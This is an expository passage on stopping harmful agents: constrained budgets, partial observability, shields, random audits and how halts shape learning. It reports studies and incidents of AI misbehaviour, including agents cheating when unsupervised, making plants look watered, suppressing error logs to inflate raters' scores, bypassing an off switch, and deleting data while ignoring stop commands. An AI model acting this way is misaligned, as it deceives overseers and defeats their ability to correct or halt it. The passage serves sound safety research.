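Researchers usually write a limit on total harm as a constrained MDP, the kind of problem Sun and colleagues started from, with a budget $d$ for the total safety cost. The budget usually applies to the average over many episodes. A policy that releases nothing in half of its episodes and 200 units in the other half therefore meets a budget of 100, even though it kills the fish whenever it releases 200 units.

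Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require every run to stay within the budget, with probability one. Their method adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state that the agent observes. It starts at $z_0 = d$, and after a step with safety cost $l_t$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}.$$

While $z$ is at least zero, the agent is scored on its task as usual. Once $z$ is negative, the agent receives a large fixed penalty $n$ at every step. This resembles the trapdoor that Sun and colleagues built for early termination, but their proof covered only worlds without randomness.

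The discount factor for safety costs, $\gamma_l$, strongly affects whether a budget limits slow harm. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$, a plant that discharged 1 unit per step forever would never exceed a budget of 100, because the discounted sum approaches 100 without reaching it. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_l$ to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the update to subtraction. The lake example also requires $\gamma_l = 1$, because waste kills as many fish whether it is discharged early or late.

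The main guarantee applies when the penalty for overspending is infinite. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, it has no chance of overspending, because any chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. It is therefore also the best of all policies that never overspend. The theory also shows that, under mild conditions, the best policy can choose actions using only the current state and the remaining budget, and that as a finite penalty grows, the optimal cost approaches the optimal cost with an infinite penalty.

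The penalty must be finite for a computer to use it. In a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but some of these runs returned at values of 10,000 and above, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems.

The experiments used simulated machines, with five training runs per method and usually 100 test runs per trained policy. In a pendulum swing-up task, the new method kept every test run within the budget when combined with any of three standard learning algorithms, while the methods that enforce the budget only on average all let some runs exceed it. In a double pendulum task, agents trained with those methods met the average budget by acting safely from some starting positions and unsafely from others, and their worst runs were about as unsafe as those of an agent with no safety limit. In a harder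 navigation task, a few runs of the new method also exceeded the budget, and it did worse on the task on average.

Hiding the remaining budget from the agent while keeping the penalty made the agent too cautious in the double-pendulum task. It left part of the budget unused and did the task worse. Hiding the budget mattered much less in the single-pendulum task, where all runs began in nearly the same position and used up the budget at a similar pace.

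Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, Sootla and colleagues could train an agent on random budgets between 5 and 100 and then give it a different one without retraining. This suggests a way to handle harm across episodes: an agent trained like this could begin its second episode at the lake with 20 units instead of 100. Nobody tested that, and the operator would still have to record the 80 units already used.

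The method does not prevent the agent from exceeding its budget during training, when it is still learning what the penalty means, and Sootla and colleagues did not treat several budgets at once. Later work extends the idea. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses training, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) addresses agents that run indefinitely and aim to maximize average reward per step. Such problems commonly limit the average cost per step too. A limit on the average suits harm that heals, but in the lake example any average above zero eventually kills the fish.

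### Does a running total solve the problem?

For the lake as described, it is enough to keep one total, never reset it, and stop the plant at 100 units. This is easy because the example specifies what to add, for how long and for whom. An operator worried about harm that nobody has seen yet knows none of these things.

The designer might track the wrong quantity, such as units of waste when the fish are sensitive to its temperature, or two chemicals separately when only their combination is poisonous. Tracking every quantity would not solve this, because each additional total can cause false halts. If an operator tracks 100 unrelated totals, each with a 1% chance of a false halt per episode, about 63% of harmless episodes will end early.

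The right period for a budget depends on how quickly the damage heals. If the lake did clear 0.5 units per step, a steady discharge of 0.4 would never do harm, and a lifetime budget of 100 units would needlessly close the plant after 250 steps. In the original lake, the same budget saves the fish. The plant's discharge record is identical in both cases, so choosing the right period requires knowledge of the lake.

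The hardest question is whose actions to count in the total. Ten plants that each release 15 units are individually far below the budget of 100, but together they put 150 into the lake. Dividing the budget among them allows each plant 10 units, but the shares would have to shrink if an eleventh plant opened. In a more extreme example from Kagan, factories with tall chimneys spread poison so thinly that nobody ever breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory, yet there are so many factories that people fall ill. No factory's own records would show a problem. Parfit gives a similar example of fishermen on a large lake. Each gains by catching more and affects every other fisherman only trivially, but when they all do this, none of them can feed their families. A total would help them only if it covered the whole lake and somebody had the authority to enforce a limit on it.

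*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines how the law lets people halt dangerous systems, from escalators to AI agents, and treats cumulative harm as a question about institutions. For any stop, Perez asks what can physically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. One of his six failure scenarios is a "drifting assistant", an ordinary AI assistant, widely used and weakly supervised, that moves beyond its assigned task one reasonable step at a time. No single step warrants a stop, and the drift is visible only when the steps are viewed together, so a regulator never has a trigger to intervene.

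Perez thinks this kind of quiet drift is a more common failure in realistic settings than agents resisting being switched off. He also finds existing law much weaker against small harms that must be stopped before they add up than against harm that is already visible. He analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. That figure covers all kinds of harm, so it is only indirect evidence about cumulative harm.

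A monitor can detect drift when somebody has defined the line that the agent must not cross. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. But the monitor needs access to the agent's steps, and when many companies run parts of the same system, perhaps none of them has the full record. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the owner of the computers can each stop part of it, and each knows only part of what it has done. Perez therefore proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to the evidence that a decision to stop must be based on.

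## Harm outside what the judge observes

A legal right to evidence, such as Perez proposes, helps only where somebody has recorded the evidence. Suppose some of the plant's waste drifts into a bay behind a headland and kills fish there too. The judge at the far shore will not detect those deaths, even if it keeps watching indefinitely and adds up everything it observes.

### What the judge and the agent each see

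*Partial observability* is the condition in which observations do not determine the true state of the world. Its standard description is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which adds observations to the usual states, actions and rewards. A halting rule needs two sets of observations, because the judge and the agent see different things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, use a model of this kind for a human and an AI assistant. For a judge who can only halt, two functions describe how the world moves and who sees what:

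$$P(s' \mid s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad O(o^J, o^A \mid s', a).$$

$P$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. $O$ is the probability that the judge then observes $o^J$ and the agent observes $o^A$. At the lake, the agent knows how much it discharges, but the judge sees only the fish. Whether an episode is harmful depends on the states, but the decision to halt depends only on the judge's observations.

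Harm can escape the judge in four ways, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | Example at the lake | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | Fish die in the bay, where nobody looks | A gauge or a second judge in the bay |
| Ambiguous signal | Fish die at the shore during a heatwave | A measurement of the waste itself |
| Late signal | Waste takes 50 steps to reach the shore | A gauge closer to the outlet |
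| Signal that the agent alters | The agent also runs a cleaning boat, which removes dead fish before the judge sees them | A sensor that the agent cannot affect |

If the observation window closes before a signal arrives, the judge never sees it, which is the problem of censoring again. The cleaning boat is the most awkward case, because the agent may be doing exactly what somebody asked it to do, and the judge can lose the evidence even if nobody intends to conceal it.

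### Same observations, same verdict

A halting rule depends only on the judge's observations. If two histories give the judge the same observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$, then up to step $t$ the rule either halts both at the same step or lets both continue. If the judge decides partly by chance, the rule halts both with the same probability over those steps.

Suppose two histories look the same to the judge, but one is harmful and the other is safe. If the judge halts both, it makes a false halt in the safe one, and if it halts neither, it misses the harmful one. Replacing a tired person with a much more capable model doesn't solve this problem unless the model also receives more observations. Knowing which history is more common helps the judge choose which error to make, but it can't eliminate both.

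Usually the observations under harm and under safety overlap without being identical. Let $Q_H$ be the distribution of what the judge would observe in harmful episodes by the last step at which halting still helps, and let $Q_S$ be the same for safe episodes. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of observations:

$$D = \max_A \, |Q_H(A) - Q_S(A)|.$$

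It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let $A$ be the set of observations on which the rule halts. The miss rate is then $1 - Q_H(A)$ and the false-halt rate is $Q_S(A)$, so

$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-halt rate} = 1 - \big(Q_H(A) - Q_S(A)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - D.$$

With a distance of 0.2 and 5% false halts, the judge misses at least 75% of harms. The same bound holds for rules that halt with some probability.

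Suppose foam appears at the shore in 25% of harmful episodes and 5% of safe ones, and the judge has no other evidence. The distance is 0.2, and a judge who halts whenever foam appears misses 75% of harmful episodes, which is exactly the bound. The result is often worse than the bound. If foam appears in 50% of harmful episodes and 30% of safe ones, the distance is still 0.2, but a judge who may halt only 5% of safe episodes has to ignore five out of six sightings, and so misses about 92% of harmful episodes.

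More observations can help a great deal if their errors are independent. Suppose the judge looks ten times per episode, and each look has a 25% chance of showing foam in a harmful episode and a 5% chance in a safe one. Halting after two sightings misses about 24% of harmful episodes and wrongly halts about 9% of safe ones. If the looks share a source of error, such as a dirty window, ten would be worth little more than one. If foam is equally common in harmful and safe episodes, more looks will not help.

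### Halting on the probability of harm

Instead of waiting for a particular sign, the judge can keep an estimate of the hidden state and halt when harm becomes likely enough. The usual name for this estimate is a *belief*, a probability $b_t(s)$ for every state $s$. In the simplest case, the agent's action depends only on the current state, and the judge's observation depends only on the new one. The update is then

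$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; O^J(o_t \mid s') \sum_s P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, b_{t-1}(s).$$

Here $O^J$ is the probability of the judge's observation, and $P^{\pi}$ averages over the actions that the agent's policy $\pi$ might take, since the judge doesn't see them. If a missed harm costs $L$ and a false halt costs $K$, the judge should halt once the probability of preventable harm reaches

$$\theta = \frac{K}{K+L}.$$

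Suppose 10% of episodes are harmful, and foam is again the only sign, appearing in 25% of harmful episodes and 5% of harmless ones. Foam raises the probability of harm to 36%, and no foam lowers it to 8%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false halt, the judge should halt when the probability of harm is above 10%. It therefore halts only on foam and misses 75% of harms, even though its probabilities are correct. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1% and the judge should halt every episode, which means not running the plant until someone installs a better sensor.

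The estimate is only as accurate as the judge's prior and knowledge of how the agent behaves. A judge who believed that 1% of episodes were harmful would put the probability of harm given foam at just under 5% and, with a threshold of 10%, would never halt. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the rules of the environment and the AI's fixed policy can form *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that things to which they give a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. A calibrated prior over possible policies can replace knowledge of the exact policy. If the AI changes its policy between runs, the human also has to know how it changes, which is difficult while the agent is still being trained.

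If the human has allowed for the AI hiding things, the human's beliefs stay calibrated but become less certain. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, while giving the human a more informative observation. The cleaning boat's action would meet this definition if the boat could have counted the dead fish and reported the number with the same effect and reward.

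The theory shows that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, because its choice of what to hide can tell the human something only the assistant knows. Forbidding every such action would therefore rule out some useful ones. When interference is judged over whole policies instead of single actions, there is always a best solution without it, though that solution may depend on conventions that people would find unnatural. A judge who catches an agent withholding information has reason to investigate, but not proof of bad aims.

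### Must a hidden fault reveal itself?

Engineers who monitor factories and networks ask a related question: if something breaks out of sight, will the visible events eventually give it away? Sampath and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, made this precise. Let $s$ be a run that ends with the hidden fault, $t$ a continuation of it, and $M$ the operation that deletes all events the judge cannot observe. The system is *diagnosable* if there is a number $n$ such that, for every such $s$ and every $t$ with at least $n$ events,

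$$\text{every possible run } w \text{ with } M(w) = M(st) \text{ contains the fault.}$$

So within $n$ events after the fault, no fault-free run of the system is consistent with the observations. The definition assumes that the system keeps producing events and never produces an endless series of invisible ones.

For example, a valve at the plant can stick open, and it has no sensor. The judge hears the pump start and stop, and would hear an alarm.

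- If a stuck valve always sets off the alarm within three pump cycles, the fault is diagnosable.
- If the alarm sounds only when the agent tries to close the valve, the fault isn't diagnosable. A plant that never tries can run forever and sound healthy.
- If the alarm sounds with probability one half in each cycle, the chance of silence after ten cycles is only 0.1%. The fault still fails the definition, because there is no fixed number of cycles after which the judge can be certain.

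For a finite system, an algorithm can do this check. It tracks every state that fits the observations so far and labels each by whether the fault has happened. The system fails the check if the labels can stay mixed forever because an endless faulty run and an endless healthy run produce the same observations.

Checking diagnosability would show the designer whether a sensor is missing before the agent runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the signal comes in time. Once the plant has committed the shore to more than 100 units, fish die there within 50 steps. The overdose is therefore diagnosable with a bound of 50 steps, but the judge detects it only when the fish die. The overdose in the bay is not diagnosable at all. The check also requires a list of every way the system can behave, so it misses any fault left off the list.

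### Shields that allow for every possible state

A *shield* is a safety filter that removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied shields that don't know the state. Such a shield tracks the *belief support* $B$, the set of all states that the system could be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set contains each state that is reachable from the old one and could have produced the observation:

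$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(o \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

The shield allows an action only if, whatever the next observation is, some way of staying safe will remain for every state in $B'$. It needs a list of the possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities.

In the lake example, a shield at the outlet might measure each discharge but not how much waste remains from earlier episodes. If that amount could be anywhere from 0 to 60 units, the shield has to assume 60 and let the plant release 40. A measurement showing at most 20 units would raise the allowance to 80. The same thing happens in one of the test games, where the agent must reach a door without meeting a faster robot. The agent sees only nearby squares but can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent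 scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

The team tested the shields on six small grid games, over 5,000 episodes with at most one violation per episode. These are the average numbers of violations for one learning algorithm:

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
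| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two settings, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. Telling the agent the belief support without blocking any actions helped it learn faster but didn't make it safe, since it still had to learn which actions were disastrous by trying them. The shield also often improved performance. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while the same agent with a shield averaged 47 steps and reached the exit.

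The zeros depend on the model. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of bad states, the model can include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. If the shield also has to keep a route to the goal open, the list of possible transitions must be exact. If earlier episodes had left 70 units in the lake when the model allowed for at most 60, the shield would approve a discharge that kills the fish. If the model left out the bay, the shield would protect only the shore.

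Size is the other obstacle, because a system with 65 states has $2^{65}-1$ possible belief supports. In the maze with traps, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, needed 18 seconds to compute a shield for 65 states and almost 10 minutes for 101. With 401 states, the computation timed out. They then split the maze into overlapping regions, computed a shield for each, and allowed an action only if all the regional shields did. This took 55 seconds for the 101-state maze and about 27 minutes for the 401-state maze. The gain is substantial, but the larger maze is still small enough to fit on a 20 by 20 grid.

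### Absent supervisors and partial views

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature world called the *absent supervisor*, which tests whether an agent behaves differently when it is unobserved. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. It can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. At the start of each episode, a coin toss decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. Stepping on the forbidden square carries a 30-point penalty only when the supervisor is present. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts the 30 points in both cases.

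Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. They acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, because the agents did what their rewards favoured. The test is weak evidence about whether an agent would work out on its own that it was being watched, since these agents could see whether the supervisor was present. But it shows that good behaviour in watched episodes need not carry over to unwatched ones. They cite the real example of diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

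Another of their worlds rewards an agent for every tomato plant that looks watered. Stepping into a bucket makes all the plants look watered, and both algorithms learned to step into it. This is a simpler version of the fourth case at the lake, except that the altered observation directly determines the agent's reward.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the person rating an agent sees only part of its work. The rater doesn't halt anything, but their position is the judge's. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true value of a sequence of states $\vec s$, and let $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$ be the probability the rater gives to sequence $\vec s'$ after seeing observations $\vec o$. The rater's estimate is then

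$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec o \mid \vec s}\;\mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec o)}\big[G(\vec s')\big],$$

and standard training from human feedback favours policies for which this estimate is high. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the result can be worse than a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the agent by more on average, and the agent's apparent score is higher.
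- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the agent by less on average, but the agent's true score is lower, because it spends effort on making a good impression.

The paper's main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it must show at least one of the two faults relative to a best policy that looks worse.

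In the paper's example, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log contains nothing about a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. A trusting rater gives an empty log a better mark than a visible error, so the agent learns to suppress errors. In one simulated case, the rater believed there was a 50% chance that an empty log meant a hidden failure. The agent still hid errors, and the rater overestimated its performance by 1.5 points on average. In a second example, the rater was too suspicious, and the agent produced long, unwanted logs to prove that it had done the work.

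Lang and colleagues also tried training that accounts for the rater's limited view. Across four test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not determine the right answer. In that case, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' feedback can establish only the average value of the two outcomes, however much of it is collected.

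The correction also requires someone to know what the rater believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses this problem by proposing to interpret feedback as a response to what the human thinks the AI did instead of what it actually did. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so the paper describes a belief by the strength of a set of features. The support for this approach so far comes from theory and toy examples.

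*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models halting itself rather than ratings. An AI can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to allow or stop the action, and the AI and the human have the same goal. In one example, the action is running a program that deletes files. The human observes whether the computer runs an old or a new system, and the AI observes which system the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

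| Computer | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should refuse on the old system, where the average is −1, and agree on the new one, where it is +2. The pair then earns 1 point on average. They earn 1.75 if the AI instead runs programs for the old system without asking and waits only with the others.

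An AI that shares the human's goals and knows something the human doesn't can have a good reason to bypass the off switch. If the human sees everything the AI sees, always waiting is among the best policies. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human only somewhat more information can make the best AI wait less often. The result shows that more information needn't increase deference. It doesn't predict how real systems will behave, because the game lasts a single step and assumes a perfectly rational human. More sensors still give the judge more evidence, but they don't ensure that the agent will leave the decision to the judge.

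### What the incident record contains

Real failures provide some evidence of how often people see trouble too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They coded 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead and people delegated, approved or watched. Four of their twelve kinds of failure bear directly on halting:

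| Failure | All 695 incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 (6%) | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| People could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 38 (5%) | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |

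An incident can appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. The sharp contrast in the second row fits what one would expect of agents that act quickly between human decisions. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates, because they cover incidents that journalists and others reported. Most of the high-autonomy cases also come from later years, so newer systems may explain part of the difference.

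The databases include only errors that somebody eventually detected, even the 152 labelled "undetected". In one of the 152, a consulting firm's report to an Australian government department contained invented references, which an academic outside the firm spotted after publication. The number of harms that nobody ever traced to an agent could be small or very large, and we can't tell which from the databases.

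Four of the incidents that the databases recorded in 2026 show how differently a judge can be too late:

| System | Harm | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, an assistant made by Anthropic | Reportedly deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop | Not which files it was removing, until the folder was gone |
| A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Deleted a company's production database and its backups | Too little, too late: the deletion took about nine seconds |
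| An agent that reconciled accounts at a financial firm | Exported 45,000 customer records | A log entry, made after the data had left |
| An agent built on OpenClaw | Deleted more than 200 emails | The deletions as they happened, but stop commands from a phone had no effect |

A better view of the files might have saved the photographs, but it would not have helped with the emails, because their owner saw the problem at once and still had to get to her computer to end the program. In the other two cases, objecting would have been useful only before the action, and nobody had placed a checkpoint at that point.

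### Random audits

If the judge cannot watch everything, an operator can examine a few episodes thoroughly. Suppose the operator audits each episode with probability $q$, independently of the others, and an audit of a harmful episode reveals the harm with probability $r$. The chance of catching at least one of $n$ harmful episodes is

$$1 - (1 - qr)^n.$$

Auditing 2% of episodes has a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful ones, if each audit reveals the harm. If an audit reveals it only half the time, the chance drops to 39%. Reaching 95% with perfect audits would require auditing nearly 6% of episodes.

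The condition on $r$ is the hard one to meet. An auditor who only rereads the judge's notes is no more likely to detect the harm than the judge was. For the bay, someone has to go there and inspect the fish after the waste has arrived. Even then, they may find nothing if the agent's cleaning boat got there first.

At an audit rate of 2%, an average of 49 harmful episodes go undetected before one is caught, even if the audits are perfect. Audits therefore suit small harms better than catastrophes, as do pauses and caps on pending episodes.

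An audit that finds no harm is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 episodes, audits 200 at random and finds no harm. The usual 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful episodes is about 1.5%, or around 150 of the 10,000.

A signal too weak to justify halting can still make audits more efficient, because an unnecessary audit is a less serious mistake than an unnecessary halt. In the earlier example, foam appears in 25% of harmful episodes and 5% of safe ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 episodes are harmful and audits are perfect. Auditing every episode with foam would take about 510 audits and find 12 or 13 of the harmful ones on average, while the same number of random audits would find two or three. The operator still needs some random audits, because the other 37 or 38 harmful episodes show no foam.

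Unpredictable inspections may also deter an agent that learns from penalties. Leike and colleagues suggested random inspections for the absent supervisor problem, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. Suppose the shortcut saves the agent 6 points and the penalty is 30. The expected penalty outweighs the saving once the operator inspects more than a fifth of episodes. If the operator inspects only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 300 points. Both figures assume that every inspection detects the violation and that the agent cannot tell which episodes the operator will inspect.

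## What an agent learns from being halted

A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if training connects the penalty with the action that caused it. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions produced a later reward, penalty or halt. At the lake, the 21st discharge makes the deaths inevitable, but the agent takes another 50 actions before the judge halts it.

### How a halt reaches earlier actions

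A learning agent evaluates an action by its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the halt at step 71 brings a penalty of 1. The return of the last discharge includes the full penalty, while the return of the 21st includes it multiplied by $\gamma^{50}$. That is 0.077 with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, and 0.605 with 0.99.

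*Monte Carlo* methods wait for the episode to end and average complete returns. *Temporal-difference* methods update an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each action's value at every step, using the estimate for the next action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. In this basic form, the effect of a halt reaches one action further back with each halted episode. The first halted episode changes the value of the 71st action, the second changes the value of the 70th, and the 51st is the first to change the value of the 21st. That change is very small, because each update passes on only a fraction $\alpha$ of the change before it.

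A common refinement, TD($\lambda$), updates many earlier actions at once, with a weight that is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back in time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, an action 50 steps back gets about 0.3% of the weight of the latest one. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticises such methods for using time as their only measure of relevance, so that more recent actions get more of the blame. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is wrong in the lake example.

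### Blame for the wrong actions

The first 21 discharges triggered the halt. The next 50 added to the eventual harm but had no effect on when the judge halted the plant. If each action receives the discounted penalty, the first 21 together get only 5% of the total blame at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 23% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Even without discounting, they get 30%, which is their share of the 71 actions. If the agent had switched on a lamp at step 70, that action would get about 12 times as much blame as the 21st discharge at $\gamma = 0.95$.

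Over many episodes, these errors cancel out. If the agent sometimes leaves the lamp off and the judge halts it just as often when it does, the average penalty is the same either way, and the agent learns that the lamp doesn't matter. But the number of episodes needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If returns vary as much as before, shrinking the penalty to 0.077 requires about 169 times as many episodes, and shrinking it to 0.605 requires 2.7 times as many. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 avoids the shrinkage, but the return then includes the full random variation in all the rewards between the action and the halt.

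*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) measured how quickly the need for data grows with the delay before a reward. On an artificial task, a temporal-difference method needed about 66,000 episodes when the delay was 10 steps and 383,000 when it was 35. A Monte Carlo method needed about 11,000 and 50,000. The paper also proves that temporal-difference learning can require a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. The measured growth was much slower, but the temporal-difference method still needed about six times as many episodes for a delay 3.5 times as long, which is a serious problem if every episode can do real damage.

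### Termination and truncation

What the agent learns from a halt also depends on how the software records the end of the episode. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two cases. *Termination* means that the agent has reached a state after which there is no more reward. *Truncation* means that the episode could have continued but somebody cut it off, usually because time ran out. The update then aims for a different target $y$:

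$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after termination} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{after truncation} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from the last state. If the agent earns 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless future is worth 100. The target is 100 if the software records the halt as a truncation and 1 if it records a termination, so recording a termination has the same effect as a penalty of 99.

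*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a time limit should count as truncation when the task has no natural end. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements for simulated walkers, especially those that often reached the time limit.

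The choice of whether to treat a time limit as the real end also determines whether harm after an episode counts. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. If the time limit counts as the real end, the best policy is to wait and jump at the last step, so that all the penalties come after the episode. Similarly, when their hopping robot was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward near the end and fall, which gained a little extra distance.

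Truncation removes the advantage of jumping late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the trap is worth −100, so a jump is worth $1 - 99 = -98$ at any step. But the agent can learn this only by spending time in the trap. At the lake, truncation at step 200 would make the agent account for waste still in transit only if it could observe the amount and if some later episodes started with that waste and ended in a halt.

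### When an early end is attractive

Termination deters an agent only if it would otherwise have gone on to earn something. Suppose the agent receives a constant reward $r$ per step, an undisturbed episode lasts $T$ steps, and a halt at step $\tau$ costs an extra penalty $P$. Without discounting, the halt costs the agent

$$r\,(T - \tau) + P.$$

At the lake, with $r = 1$ and $P = 0$, a halt at step 71 reduces the agent's total reward by 129. With $r = -1$, perhaps because running the plant costs money, the same halt increases the total by 129, so the best policy causes the halt unless the penalty $P$ exceeds 129.

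Both effects appear in simple experiments. In a task that Harutyunyan and colleagues built, each step gives a reward of -1 and the final state gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is to take a shortcut that ends the episode at once. Pardo and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a simulated robot that received a bonus for staying upright learned to stay in place and collect it.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy if all episodes have the same length. A halting rule makes episode lengths vary, so the same change can turn an agent that avoids halts into one that seeks them. This effect largely disappears if the software records halts as truncations, because the agent then counts the same estimated future reward whether or not it is halted. In that case, the agent learns nothing from a halt unless the designer attaches an explicit penalty to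 it.

### Avoiding halts without doing the task

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from a supervisor with an emergency stop. The agents do not know the true reward and observe only whether the supervisor stopped them.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor stops the agent when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For any policy, let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time the agent spends taking that action in that state. The policy's intervention rate is then

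$$\mathcal I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

If we treat each policy's list of shares as a point in space, all possible policies together fill a solid with flat sides. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum of the shares, the policies that minimize it form a *face* of this solid, which may be a single corner or a large flat side. An agent that learns only to avoid interventions can end up with any policy on that face.

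Pronovost and colleagues measure how *informative* the supervisor's interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face:

$$\max_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal D_{\min}} \sum_{s,a} \big(d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\big)\, r^*(s,a)$$

Here $\mathcal D_{\min}$ is the face and $r^*$ is the true reward. A small difference means that any policy that avoids interventions also does the task well. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from an expert's single best choice, only the expert's policy remains, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, a huge number of policies remain, including useless ones. The paper also proves that no fixed way of choosing among them works for every task, because whenever at least two points remain, there is some reward for which the chosen point isn't the best.

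An action can also be off the face even though the supervisor never stops it, because it leads to states where an intervention is unavoidable. So an agent that learns to avoid halts can in principle also learn to avoid the commitment point, as long as the halt eventually comes.

In the team's clearest example, an agent must land a simulated spacecraft, and a supervisor stops it if it descends too quickly near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, an existing method that teaches only the avoidance of interventions, stayed away from the ground altogether, so it never had to be stopped but also never landed.

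Their own method, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy $\pi_0$ that knows something about the task, perhaps from imitating demonstrations. It penalizes the agent both for interventions and for departing from that policy:

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

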